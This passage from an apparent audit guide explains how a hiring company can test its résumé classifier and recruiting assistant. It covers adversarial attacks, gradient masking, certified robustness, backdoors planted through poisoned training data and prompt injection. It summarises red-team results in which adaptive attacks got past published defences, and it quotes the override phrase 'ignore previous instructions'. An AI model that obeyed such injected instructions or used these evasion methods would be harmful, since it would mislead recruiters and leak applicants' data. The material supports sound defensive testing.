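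In the SI-10 procedure, the attacker is an applicant who sees a score after each of 20 attempts. The 60% criterion in the table is lower than the 95% in the SI-10 claim because it applies to a stronger attacker, such as a former engineer who kept a copy of the classifier and can run it as often as he likes. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence gathered under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another, so the company needs to report the two results separately.

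### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker may choose the worst permitted version of each input. Let *f* be the classifier, *xᵢ* one of *n* test inputs, *yᵢ* its correct label, and Δ(*xᵢ*) the set of permitted versions of *xᵢ*, including the original. Then:

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over *x′* in Δ(*xᵢ*) of **1**[*f*(*x′*) = *yᵢ*]

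The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is therefore 0 if the classifier is wrong on even one permitted version, and 1 otherwise.

Testers cannot try every altered version of a résumé or photograph, so they search for versions that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust for that input, but a search that finds none may have been poor. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's robust accuracy on the test set, and a better attack could lower it.

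Researchers often call the measured figure "robust accuracy" too. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues popularised the term for accuracy under one attack with a fixed number of steps. An auditor who reads "robust accuracy: 80%" in a supplier's report should ask which attack was used.

### How gradient-based attacks work

Most of this research concerns images, where Δ(*x*) is usually a distance limit. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, which people rarely notice.

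An attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction at once:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any value that exceeds the limit back within it. It is slower but usually a much stronger attack.

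Tiny changes to an input can mislead a classifier because their effects add up. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a simple linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02. A test with random noise, or with random typing errors in a résumé, is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker.

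Testing a text classifier takes an extra step because words, unlike numbers, can't be changed by small amounts. Neural networks for text first turn each word into a list of numbers. The tester can estimate the effect of swapping one word for another by multiplying the difference between their lists by the gradient. The tester then tries the most promising swaps on the classifier.

### Why so many defences failed later

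Auditors have reason to be cautious about robustness claims, because many early defences that did well against FGSM or PGD were later broken by other researchers. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how many of these defences relied on gradient masking, which made the gradient useless to the attacker but did not remove the harmful inputs. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such defences, identifies masked or obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims.

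Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Some of them were so confident that the computer rounded their outputs to exactly 1 and 0. This made the gradient zero, so the attack had no direction to follow and the models looked robust. A modified loss function overcame the problem. A hiring classifier that gives most weak résumés a score of 0.000 could wrongly appear robust for the same reason.

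The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose the hiring company adds a filter that blocks any résumé with more than 12 fashionable business phrases. An off-the-shelf attack that inserts 20 will fail every time, and the company could report a perfect score, even though an adaptive attacker could get past the filter by inserting 12.

Some defences hold up under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. Under adaptive attack, one defence's accuracy collapsed, while two that rebuilt more realistic images lost only a little. Standard attacks alone would not have shown this difference as clearly.

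#### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak testing less common. It is an ensemble, a fixed set of attacks that run one after another, and an input counts as robust only if it survives them all. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four components:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, aiming for any wrong answer.
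- Auto-PGD with a different loss function, aiming for particular wrong answers.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses only the model's outputs.

The last of these needs no gradient, so masking does not stop it. The fixed settings also prevent researchers from choosing a weak configuration, deliberately or not. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls the original re-test of more than 50 defended models the largest empirical finding in its literature. The re-test's figures were often more than ten percentage points below the published ones.

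AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers, but an auditor shouldn't treat its results as conclusive, because its attacks do not adapt to new defences and developers have had six years to learn how they work. It also needs inputs that it can change by small amounts, so nobody can run it directly on a résumé. The hiring company has to assemble its own set of different attacks on the same principle.

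Adaptive attacks used to need a specialist. In the later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research code. Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far stronger. An auditor therefore has little reason to skip adaptive attacks because of cost, and should assume that a determined applicant can get similar help from AI.

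#### Checking the attack

An attack can fail because its code has a bug, so the tester should test the attack too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* repeats advice from 2019 to use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds, and verify that each has converged, meaning that more steps no longer help. For the hiring classifier, four checks would catch most problems:

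- Remove the limit. If the attacker may replace a weak résumé with a successful candidate's, every attack should succeed. If 100 out of 1,000 fail, something is wrong with the test.
- Loosen the limit gradually. Accuracy should never rise when the attacker has more freedom. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found an attack whose results did not worsen steadily as the limit grew, a sign that it was failing for technical reasons.
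- Compare with an attack that uses only scores. If it beats the one that uses the weights, the gradients are probably misleading.
- Double the number of steps. If many more résumés get through, the search stopped too early.

The third check can also be reassuring. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ran all of AutoAttack on its models and found nothing beyond what the Auto-PGD attacks had already found. This is consistent with unmasked gradients, but a better attack could still exist.

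### What image classifiers achieve

The best-known public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. Its 186 models, published up to 2024, had gone through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all of them and compared each model's ordinary accuracy with that of a similar model trained normally.

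| Test images and limit | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value within 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change within 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each value within 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, each value within 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

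CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. "Total change" is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. After years of work on this simple task, changes that people can barely see still lower the best model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

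The last column of the table is less exact than the others because Bunzel found no normal model of exactly the same design for about half of the 186 and used a related one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. Even so, hardening clearly reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs, and a supplier who reports only accuracy under attack is hiding that loss. The hiring company can measure its own loss by comparing the hardened classifier with the unhardened version that the auditor uses to check the criterion.

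These percentages don't transfer to résumés, but two practical findings from 2026 do. The first is that repeating the same training method can produce a robust model one time and a fragile one the next. One cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the weak attack used in its training but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that one fast training method avoided this failure only half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. If the safeguard did nothing, four successes would still happen by luck one time in 16, so more runs are needed to confirm the improvement. The method's inconsistency without the safeguard matters more to an auditor, because it means that a test of one version is weak evidence about the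 next, even if the company trained both the same way.

A second problem is that shortcuts in testing can inflate robustness scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computing time by using a quarter of the test images, leaving out one of AutoAttack's components and cutting the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a small error that the paper discloses. A tester who takes similar shortcuts with a new kind of model has no leaderboard scores to compare against, so a much larger error could go unnoticed.

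### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Running attacks can only find failures, whereas a certificate proves that none exist within a stated limit, even under attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get a certificate for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *p*_A be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change to the input whose ℓ₂ distance is less than

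*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With only two classes this simplifies to *R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). If σ is 0.25 and 90% of noisy copies get the leading answer, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. If 99% do, it is 0.58.

A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each between 0 and 1, it allows each value to change by about 1.5/255, far less than the usual 8/255. More noise increases σ but also makes the images harder to recognise, so *p*_A falls and the classifier makes more mistakes.

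The certificate has other limits that an auditor should look for:

- It covers the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies the majority vote and then deploys the single model underneath has no certificate for its live system.
- It guarantees a constant answer, which may be wrong. The useful figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct answer and a large enough *R*.
- The tester estimates *p*_A from samples, so each certificate carries a small chance of error, often set at 0.1%. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the method cannot then certify a radius above about 3.8σ.
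- Each certificate applies to one input, and new inputs need their own.

Where certified accuracy is available, it complements an attack by giving a lower estimate of robust accuracy for the same classifier and limit, while the attack gives an upper estimate. If certified accuracy is 55% and accuracy under attack is 62%, better attacks could lower the measured accuracy on those test inputs by at most seven percentage points, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates.

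### From pixels to résumés

Distance limits make sense for images because a small distance means that the picture looks the same. In a résumé, a small edit can change the facts. A limit of five changed words would allow an applicant to falsely change "managed a team of 2" to "managed a team of 12", but would forbid rewording every sentence, which may change 400 words without altering any facts.

Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, which can certify that an answer will stay the same if a limited number of words are changed. A certificate for three changed words is valid and useful, but the same objection applies, because an applicant can change more than three.

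For the hiring classifier, Δ(*x*) should be the set of edits that an applicant could make to a résumé without changing its facts. The company has to describe this set in words and have people judge the doubtful cases.

| Edit | In the permitted set? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, new order, different layout | Yes | Every applicant can do this honestly |
| Self-promotional sentences with no new qualifications | Yes | Easy to write and hard to forbid |
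| Text that the classifier reads but people cannot see | Yes, counted separately | A real attack with its own remedy |
| An invented degree or employer | No | Background checks have to catch this |
| A different person's résumé | No | It is useful only for checking the attack |

The second row has experimental support. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added subtle self-promotion to résumés that language models then ranked. The self-promotion reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. The size of the effect may differ for a trained classifier, but the pattern probably applies there too, because the hiring company also invites a fixed share of applicants. Testing résumés one at a time against last year's cut-off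 therefore measures what the first few manipulators would gain.

For the third row, *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) lists white text, a font size of zero and document metadata among the ways to hide text in a résumé. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) warns that human reviewers may not see such changes. An applicant could hide a copy of the job advertisement this way to raise the classifier's score. Hidden instructions to the assistant are prompt injection and need different tests. Barach counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes. The company should adopt that rule, because an applicant gains nothing by moving from the bottom 5% to the middle if the outcome stays the same.

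The tester should submit every manipulated résumé that fools the classifier as a file through the upload page. Text extraction may drop a special character or merge two columns, and an attack that works only on the engineer's clean text does not threaten the live system.

### The test on 1,000 résumés

The company draws 1,000 résumés at random from past applications that two recruiters agreed should not lead to an interview. A score below last year's cut-off counts as correct. The test excludes strong résumés because their writers have no reason to seek a lower score. The tester has the classifier's weights and tries three attacks on each résumé. Recruiters then discard any altered version that changes a fact.

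| Attack | Résumés still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 930 |
| Word substitution guided by the weights | 741 |
| Added self-promotional sentences | 702 |
| Search using only scores | 765 |
| All three, counting a résumé only if it survives each one | 620 |

Measured robust accuracy is 62%. A company that counted only the most successful single attack would report 70.2%, because some résumés that the classifier gets right under that attack are misclassified under others.

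The 1,000 résumés are a sample, so the 62% figure has a margin of error. The usual 95% interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 59% to 65%. The estimate meets the 60% criterion, but the interval extends below it. If the true rate under these attacks were exactly 60%, a random sample of 1,000 would still give 62% or more about one time in ten.

Whether the company passes depends on what "at least 60%" refers to, which the entry in its security plan doesn't specify. The auditor should have settled this before the test. Requiring the lower limit to reach 60% is better, because the company is then less likely to pass by drawing a lucky sample. To meet that requirement, it would have needed about 630 correct results out of 1,000, or a sample of about 2,300 if the rate stayed at 62%. The company must not add résumés a few at a time and stop as soon as the result looks good, because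 that would make a lucky pass much more likely.

The interval does not account for a weak attack. Suppose a second tester spends another week on the 620 survivors and gets 40 of them over the cut-off. Robust accuracy falls to 58%, and now the estimate fails too. A larger sample would not have revealed this problem. The finding therefore has to include the attacks, the time spent and the tester's access alongside the percentage.

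The company must also report accuracy on strong résumés. A classifier that ignored the text and invited 20% of applicants by lottery would be unaffected by rewording. It would keep about 80% of the weak résumés below the cut-off, well above the 60% criterion, but it would also reject about 80% of the strong candidates.

### Poisoned training data

All these attacks happen after training, and a classifier that withstands them can still contain a backdoor. Suppose a coaching firm tells 40 of its strongest clients to list the same fictitious certificate on their job applications. The hiring company interviews most of them on their merits. The next classifier is trained on their applications and learns to associate the certificate with getting an interview. A year later, the firm sells the certificate to weak applicants to help them get past the classifier.

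Those 40 applications are 0.08% of the 50,000. An auditor who reads 500 applications chosen at random has about a one in three chance of seeing any of them, and a single one would look normal. The auditor needs several kinds of evidence because each covers a different part of the process.

#### Provenance

Provenance records show where each training example came from, when it arrived and who assigned its outcome. NIST proposes SR-4, the control on provenance, in its draft overlay but has not yet written any text for AI systems. The auditor can pick 60 examples from the training set and trace each to an application in the personnel archive, then pick 60 applications from the archive and trace them forward to the training set. The first check can find inserted examples, and the second can find removed or altered ones. Neither check will expose the coaching firm, because its clients are real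 applicants.

#### Integrity checks

The company should record a checksum for the training set when it approves the data and compare it when training begins. It should do the same for the training code and the finished model. SI-7 covers this kind of integrity check. SA-10(6) also requires the updates a developer distributes to be exactly as the master copies specify.

Neither a matching checksum nor a valid signature on the master copy can reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the master copy already contains the backdoor.

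#### Screening and planted examples

Screening means searching the data for suspicious patterns. An engineer can list unusual phrases and compare how often applicants who used them got interviews. If a certificate appears in 40 applications and 38 of those applicants got interviews, compared with an average of 20%, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a real, respected qualification could produce the same pattern, so someone has to check whether the certificate exists. Screening for wrong labels would find nothing here, because the company made the right decision about each applicant.

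Once the auditor has identified a suspect phrase, they can test the model by adding it to 200 weak résumés and adding a harmless phrase of similar length to copies of the same 200. If the suspect phrase lifts 90 of them over the cut-off and the harmless one lifts 3, the company has a problem, whatever its origin. The company can then retrain the model without the 40 applications and see whether the effect disappears.

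The auditor can also measure how well the screening works. A tester plants 20 different triggers in an isolated copy of the training data, and the engineers run their normal screening without knowing what to look for. If they find 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The result applies only to triggers like the ones the tester planted. Researchers showed in 2026 that training data can pass screening and still harm the model trained on it.

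| Where the tampering happens | Provenance records | Checksums | Data screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone applies in the normal way with a planted phrase | Show a genuine applicant | Match | May find the phrase |
| Someone alters the archive after approval | May show a mismatch with the original application | Reveal the change if the company recorded one for the data | May find the pattern |
| An engineer tampers with the training run | Show nothing unusual | Match, if the company records them afterwards | Finds nothing, since the data is clean |
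| Someone replaces the approved model file | Show nothing unusual | Reveal the change | Finds nothing |

The third row needs a separate check. A second engineer can retrain the model from the approved data and code and compare the two models' scores on a fixed set of résumés. Small differences are normal, because training usually involves some randomness. If the models agree closely on nearly every résumé, but one gives much higher scores to a few that contain an odd phrase, the auditor should ask to see the original training logs.

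## Testing language models and agents against prompt attacks

The hiring company needs to test its assistant differently from its classifier. The classifier produces a score, so a tester can measure robust accuracy by counting the weak résumés that cross the cut-off. The assistant writes free text for recruiters, and an attacker might want it to invent a qualification, disparage a rival or reveal someone else's application.

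Besides prompt injection, prompt attacks include jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Injection is the bigger worry here because the users are the company's own recruiters, but the résumés come from strangers.

### Why input validation transfers poorly to free text

Input validation works well when software can separate data from commands. For example, a program that looks up an applicant called O'Brien can send the command and the name to the database separately. The database then treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

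A language model has no separate channel of this kind for the résumé. Training makes the model likely to follow the company's instructions and treat the résumé as text to read, but unusual wording can overcome this learned tendency.

A filter can't fully replace the missing boundary. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" stops careless attackers, but it also blocks the résumé of a security engineer who quotes the phrase to describe her work. A more careful attacker can get past the filter with text that looks like a routine note on personnel policy. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of honest résumés, it would shut out about 2,000 applicants a year.

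Some conventional checks still help. The upload page can compare the text it extracts with what a person would see, and remove anything hidden. An attacker then has to put the instructions where a recruiter might notice them.

### What the AICM asks auditors to look at

Three AICM controls deal with these attacks most directly. AIS-11 concerns agents, which are systems that let a model act through software tools, for example by searching files or sending email. The steps below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers, which apply to the company for its assistant, and for model providers, which apply to its supplier.

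| Control | What it requires | Evidence from the hiring company | Evidence from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-09 Input Validation | Checking, filtering, changing or blocking inputs that match hostile or unwanted patterns | Up-to-date filters for attacks in ordinary language, code, images and several languages; red-team reports and the improvements that followed | Similar checks within the model service; metrics for detecting hostile inputs |
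| AIS-10 Output Validation | The same treatment for outputs | Checks for unsafe text, such as output that another program might run as code, and for harmful actions; red-team reports | Similar checks within the model service; metrics for unsafe outputs |
| AIS-11 Agents Security Boundaries | Security boundaries for agents | A list of each agent's role, permitted actions and interfaces; technical enforcement; logs; confirmation steps in sensitive areas | Built-in safeguards; documented limits on use in agents; monitoring for signs of misuse |

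The guidelines call for regular red teaming under AIS-09 and AIS-10 but don't specify a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. The company can set both as acceptance criteria under AIS-05, the security testing control, which requires such criteria for new systems and new versions.

AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model clearly distinguish instructions from data, and auditors look for evidence such as special markers around user content. This control needs extra care because a company can easily show that the markers exist without showing that the model still treats the marked content as data under attack. Research on whether models do so is discouraging.

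### What attackers achieved in 2025 and 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed wordings, scored the results and kept the best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

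| Kind of defence | Defence | Result under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success, compared with as little as 1% for a fixed set of attacks |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% success |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% success, compared with 2% for a fixed set |
| | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% success |
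| Filters that screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% success |
| | PIGuard | 71% success |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Attackers switched the model to another task, which it did with over 80% accuracy |

Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, similar to the markers an auditor might accept under AIS-15. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarise the material. If both runs trigger the same action, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. Attackers who knew this design exploited it by adding a condition telling the model to behave normally when summarising, so the harmful action appeared in only one run.

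The 12 results can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different benchmarks. They also show what a determined attacker can do, which is more than most applicants would attempt. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But a supplier's report of "1% success" for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who adapts.

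#### Public competitions

Competitions test models against many people with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, such as instructions placed in a résumé. For a selected subset of attacks, the success rate against most models was near 100% within ten queries.

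*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each scenario gave a model an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of the material the model would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

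Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. One group of 19 successful attacks opened with harmless content, such as a job application, before adding the instructions. Together, these attacks worked on nine of the models.

The tested models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Unlike applicants, the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but they had only one turn in which to succeed. Several of the paper's authors work for developers whose models were tested, but the attackers saw the models under random names.

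The percentages also depend on what counts as an attempt. The later competition had 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for grading. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their rates from all attempts. In the earlier competition, 62,000 successes out of 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, yet the paper gives an overall average of 12.7%, presumably calculated on a different basis. An auditor who receives a success rate should ask how many successes and attempts it was calculated from.

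#### Developers' own results

Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resisting prompt injection. The tests included adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

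These are good reasons to prefer a recent model, but none of those settings involves a recruiter's assistant reading résumés. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so the hiring company should check which configuration a result applies to.

Adaptive attacks are also the main problem for newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks that disguise a request almost never worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks, in which the wording is revised after each refusal.

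VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that only one of the developers it compared had published how often attacks succeed as the number of attempts increases. It also cited an independent test of GPT-5.2 in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The hiring company should ask its supplier for attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

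### A test procedure for the assistant

The company should begin by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, because "the assistant was manipulated" is too vague to count. Suppose the assistant can currently search all applications and send email:

| Harmful outcome | What counts as success for the attacker | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| False credit | The answer mentions a qualification that is not in the résumé | A person compares the answer with the visible résumé |
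| Undeserved recommendation | The assistant recommends the altered résumé but not the original | Repeated runs on both versions |
| Disclosure | The answer contains an invented phone number planted in another applicant's file | Automatic text search |
| Unrequested action | The assistant sends an email that the recruiter did not ask for | Automatic check of the action log |

Auditors need to compare how often the assistant recommends weak applicants on the original and altered résumés, because it may occasionally do so without any attack. If it recommends them in 4% of runs on the originals and 5% on the altered versions, the attack has probably achieved little.

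#### Access and budget

An applicant normally submits one résumé and never sees the assistant's answer. But if the supplier sells the same model to the public, the applicant can practise the attack on it repeatedly. The company should account for this when it sets limits on testing, for example by allowing each tester 40 hours and 5,000 automated attempts on an isolated copy of the system.

Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence, which for the assistant means its standing instructions and filter rules. If the filter produces a confidence score, automated attackers should receive that too, so they can tell whether a new wording is closer to success.

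#### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of malicious résumés takes little effort to rerun after every change, and rerunning it shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. The set should include attacks in several languages and in every file format the company accepts. It becomes easier to pass over time because developers can train the system on its attacks.

The company therefore needs adaptive attackers as well, preferably both people and software. In a 2025 test on selected defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The models that drive automated attacks have improved much since then, so the gap may be smaller now. People may still know things that a general attack program doesn't, such as which claims a recruiter would accept without checking.

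#### Checking the grader

Testers often use another language model to grade thousands of answers. This grader can make mistakes, and it can also follow the injected instructions itself if an answer repeats them. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

Simple program checks are better than model judges when they can determine the outcome. Dziemian and colleagues used program checks to detect harmful actions and a language model to judge whether the final answer concealed the attack. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, three judge models reviewed each apparent success, and the majority verdict was used. This reduces random errors, but three similar models may make the same mistakes. Rechecking only apparent successes also leaves out any successful attacks that the original grader missed.

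To check for missed successes, the auditor can give the grader 50 answers that people have confirmed as successful attacks. If it flags only 40, it misses about 20% of successful attacks. False alarms also matter, because a grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would report about six successes in a test of 300 attacks that all failed.

#### Repeating runs and recording the set-up

A language model's answers vary, so one run may miss a real weakness. If an attack works 20% of the time, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and ten runs all miss it about 11% of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again. The auditor should set the number of runs in advance and report how many times the attack succeeded.

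The record should include the model's version identifier, the full standing instructions, the available tools and their permissions, the filters, the sampling settings, the date, every attempt, and whether the model used extra reasoning before it answered. In the same reruns, 30% of the attacks worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons first, and 35% on the version that doesn't. An auditor who tests one setting shouldn't assume the result applies to the other.

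### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the company tests 300 different malicious résumés and none misleads the assistant. The formula for a clean sample of model changes also applies here and gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the attack success rate. If the grader misses 20% of successful attacks, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

The calculation treats the résumés as a random sample of independent attacks. If a tester made them by copying ten templates 30 times each, copies of the same template would probably succeed or fail together. The evidence would then be closer to that from ten attacks than from 300, and the upper limit when all ten attacks fail is 26%.

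A success rate of 1% can still matter. Even if only one applicant in 1,000 tries an injection, the company faces 200 attempts a year. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean results.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports benchmark success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and over 99% for 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so further attempts on them added little. Assuming independence can also underestimate the success rate, since an attacker who learns from each failure may do better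 on the tenth attempt than on the first.

Neither the 1% limit nor the 63% probability covers an attacker who adapts. A tester might study the assistant's answers for two days and find a wording that makes it invent a qualification in seven runs out of ten. This wouldn't contradict the clean result on the set of 300, which didn't include that wording. If a website then sold the wording to 100 applicants, the company could expect it to work for about 70 of them. The audit report should give the two results separately.

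### Limiting what the assistant can do

An auditor can test the assistant's permissions much more conclusively than its resistance to malicious prompts. Suppose the company now lets the assistant read only the résumé the recruiter has open and stops it from sending email. The auditor can bypass the model, sign in with the assistant's credentials, and try to open another applicant's file, send a message and change a score. The server should refuse each request.

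This test assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model does. Its result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attack prompts, and the list of tools and records is finite. If the server allows a forbidden action, engineers can correct the permission and repeat the same test.

Limits on an agent's actions have to be enforced outside the model, because an injection may override a standing instruction such as "Never send email". The AICM guidelines for AIS-11 cover both technical enforcement and stronger prompts, but an auditor should accept only technical enforcement as proof that the agent's actions are limited.

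A real boundary can still have gaps. Even without an email tool, the assistant can leak an applicant's details by including them in the address of an image link in its answer. The recruiter's browser may then send those details to an outside server when it loads the image. The company can close this gap by removing links and images from answers, which is a good use of AIS-10, and the auditor should search for similar routes.

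Permissions also don't prevent misuse of a permitted action. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the model's normal task. In one scenario, an email assistant marked an urgent message about a contract deadline as read, so the user would miss it. The hiring assistant has to describe résumés to be useful, so it can always describe one too favourably. To address that risk, the company needs the persuasion tests and recruiters who read the résumé before they decide.

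Tighter permissions make the assistant less useful. An assistant that sees one résumé at a time can't compare two candidates or find every applicant who speaks Portuguese. If it can't send interview invitations, recruiters have to send them, and sending 40,000 a year at three minutes each takes 2,000 hours.

As a compromise, the assistant could extract fixed fields from each résumé separately, such as languages and years of experience, and ordinary software could compare them. A hidden instruction in one résumé could then falsify only that applicant's entry, but recruiters would lose details that don't fit a field. The assistant could also draft invitations and wait for a recruiter to approve them. At 15 seconds each, approvals would take about 170 hours a year, and a recruiter who has approved 200 drafts in a row may stop reading them.

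Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, but their competition did not measure how much these restrictions would hinder users. The hiring company can measure this by giving recruiters 100 typical tasks with and without the restrictions. If they complete 95 with full access and 80 with the restrictions, managers can use the 15 lost tasks to decide which permissions are worth restoring.

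## Auditing privacy compliance and leakage from models

The hiring company trained its classifier on 50,000 real job applications, so an auditor has to check whether the company was allowed to use them this way. The auditor also has to check whether anyone can extract information about an applicant from the model. Passing one check doesn't mean passing the other. For example, a company with a sound legal basis can still train a model that reveals who applied. The auditor can answer most of the legal question from records, but has to attack the model to test for leakage.

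The legal examples below come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because European regulators have published detailed guidance on trained models.

### Tracing the applications through the rules

The PT controls in SP 800-53, which cover the processing of personal information, are in the privacy baseline but in none of the security baselines, so a company that adopted only the moderate security baseline has none of them. NIST's draft outline for predictive AI proposes only some of these controls: PT-3(1) on data tagging, PT-4 on consent, PT-6 on notices that federal agencies publish, and PT-7 on sensitive categories. It has no text for them yet, and it leaves out PT-2 and the base control PT-3, which cover the authority and the purpose for processing. The hiring company should adopt the whole privacy baseline.

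| Step | Control | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | PT-3 | The privacy notice that applicants saw, for each year in the training data |
| Legal basis | PT-2 | A written assessment with a date before training began |
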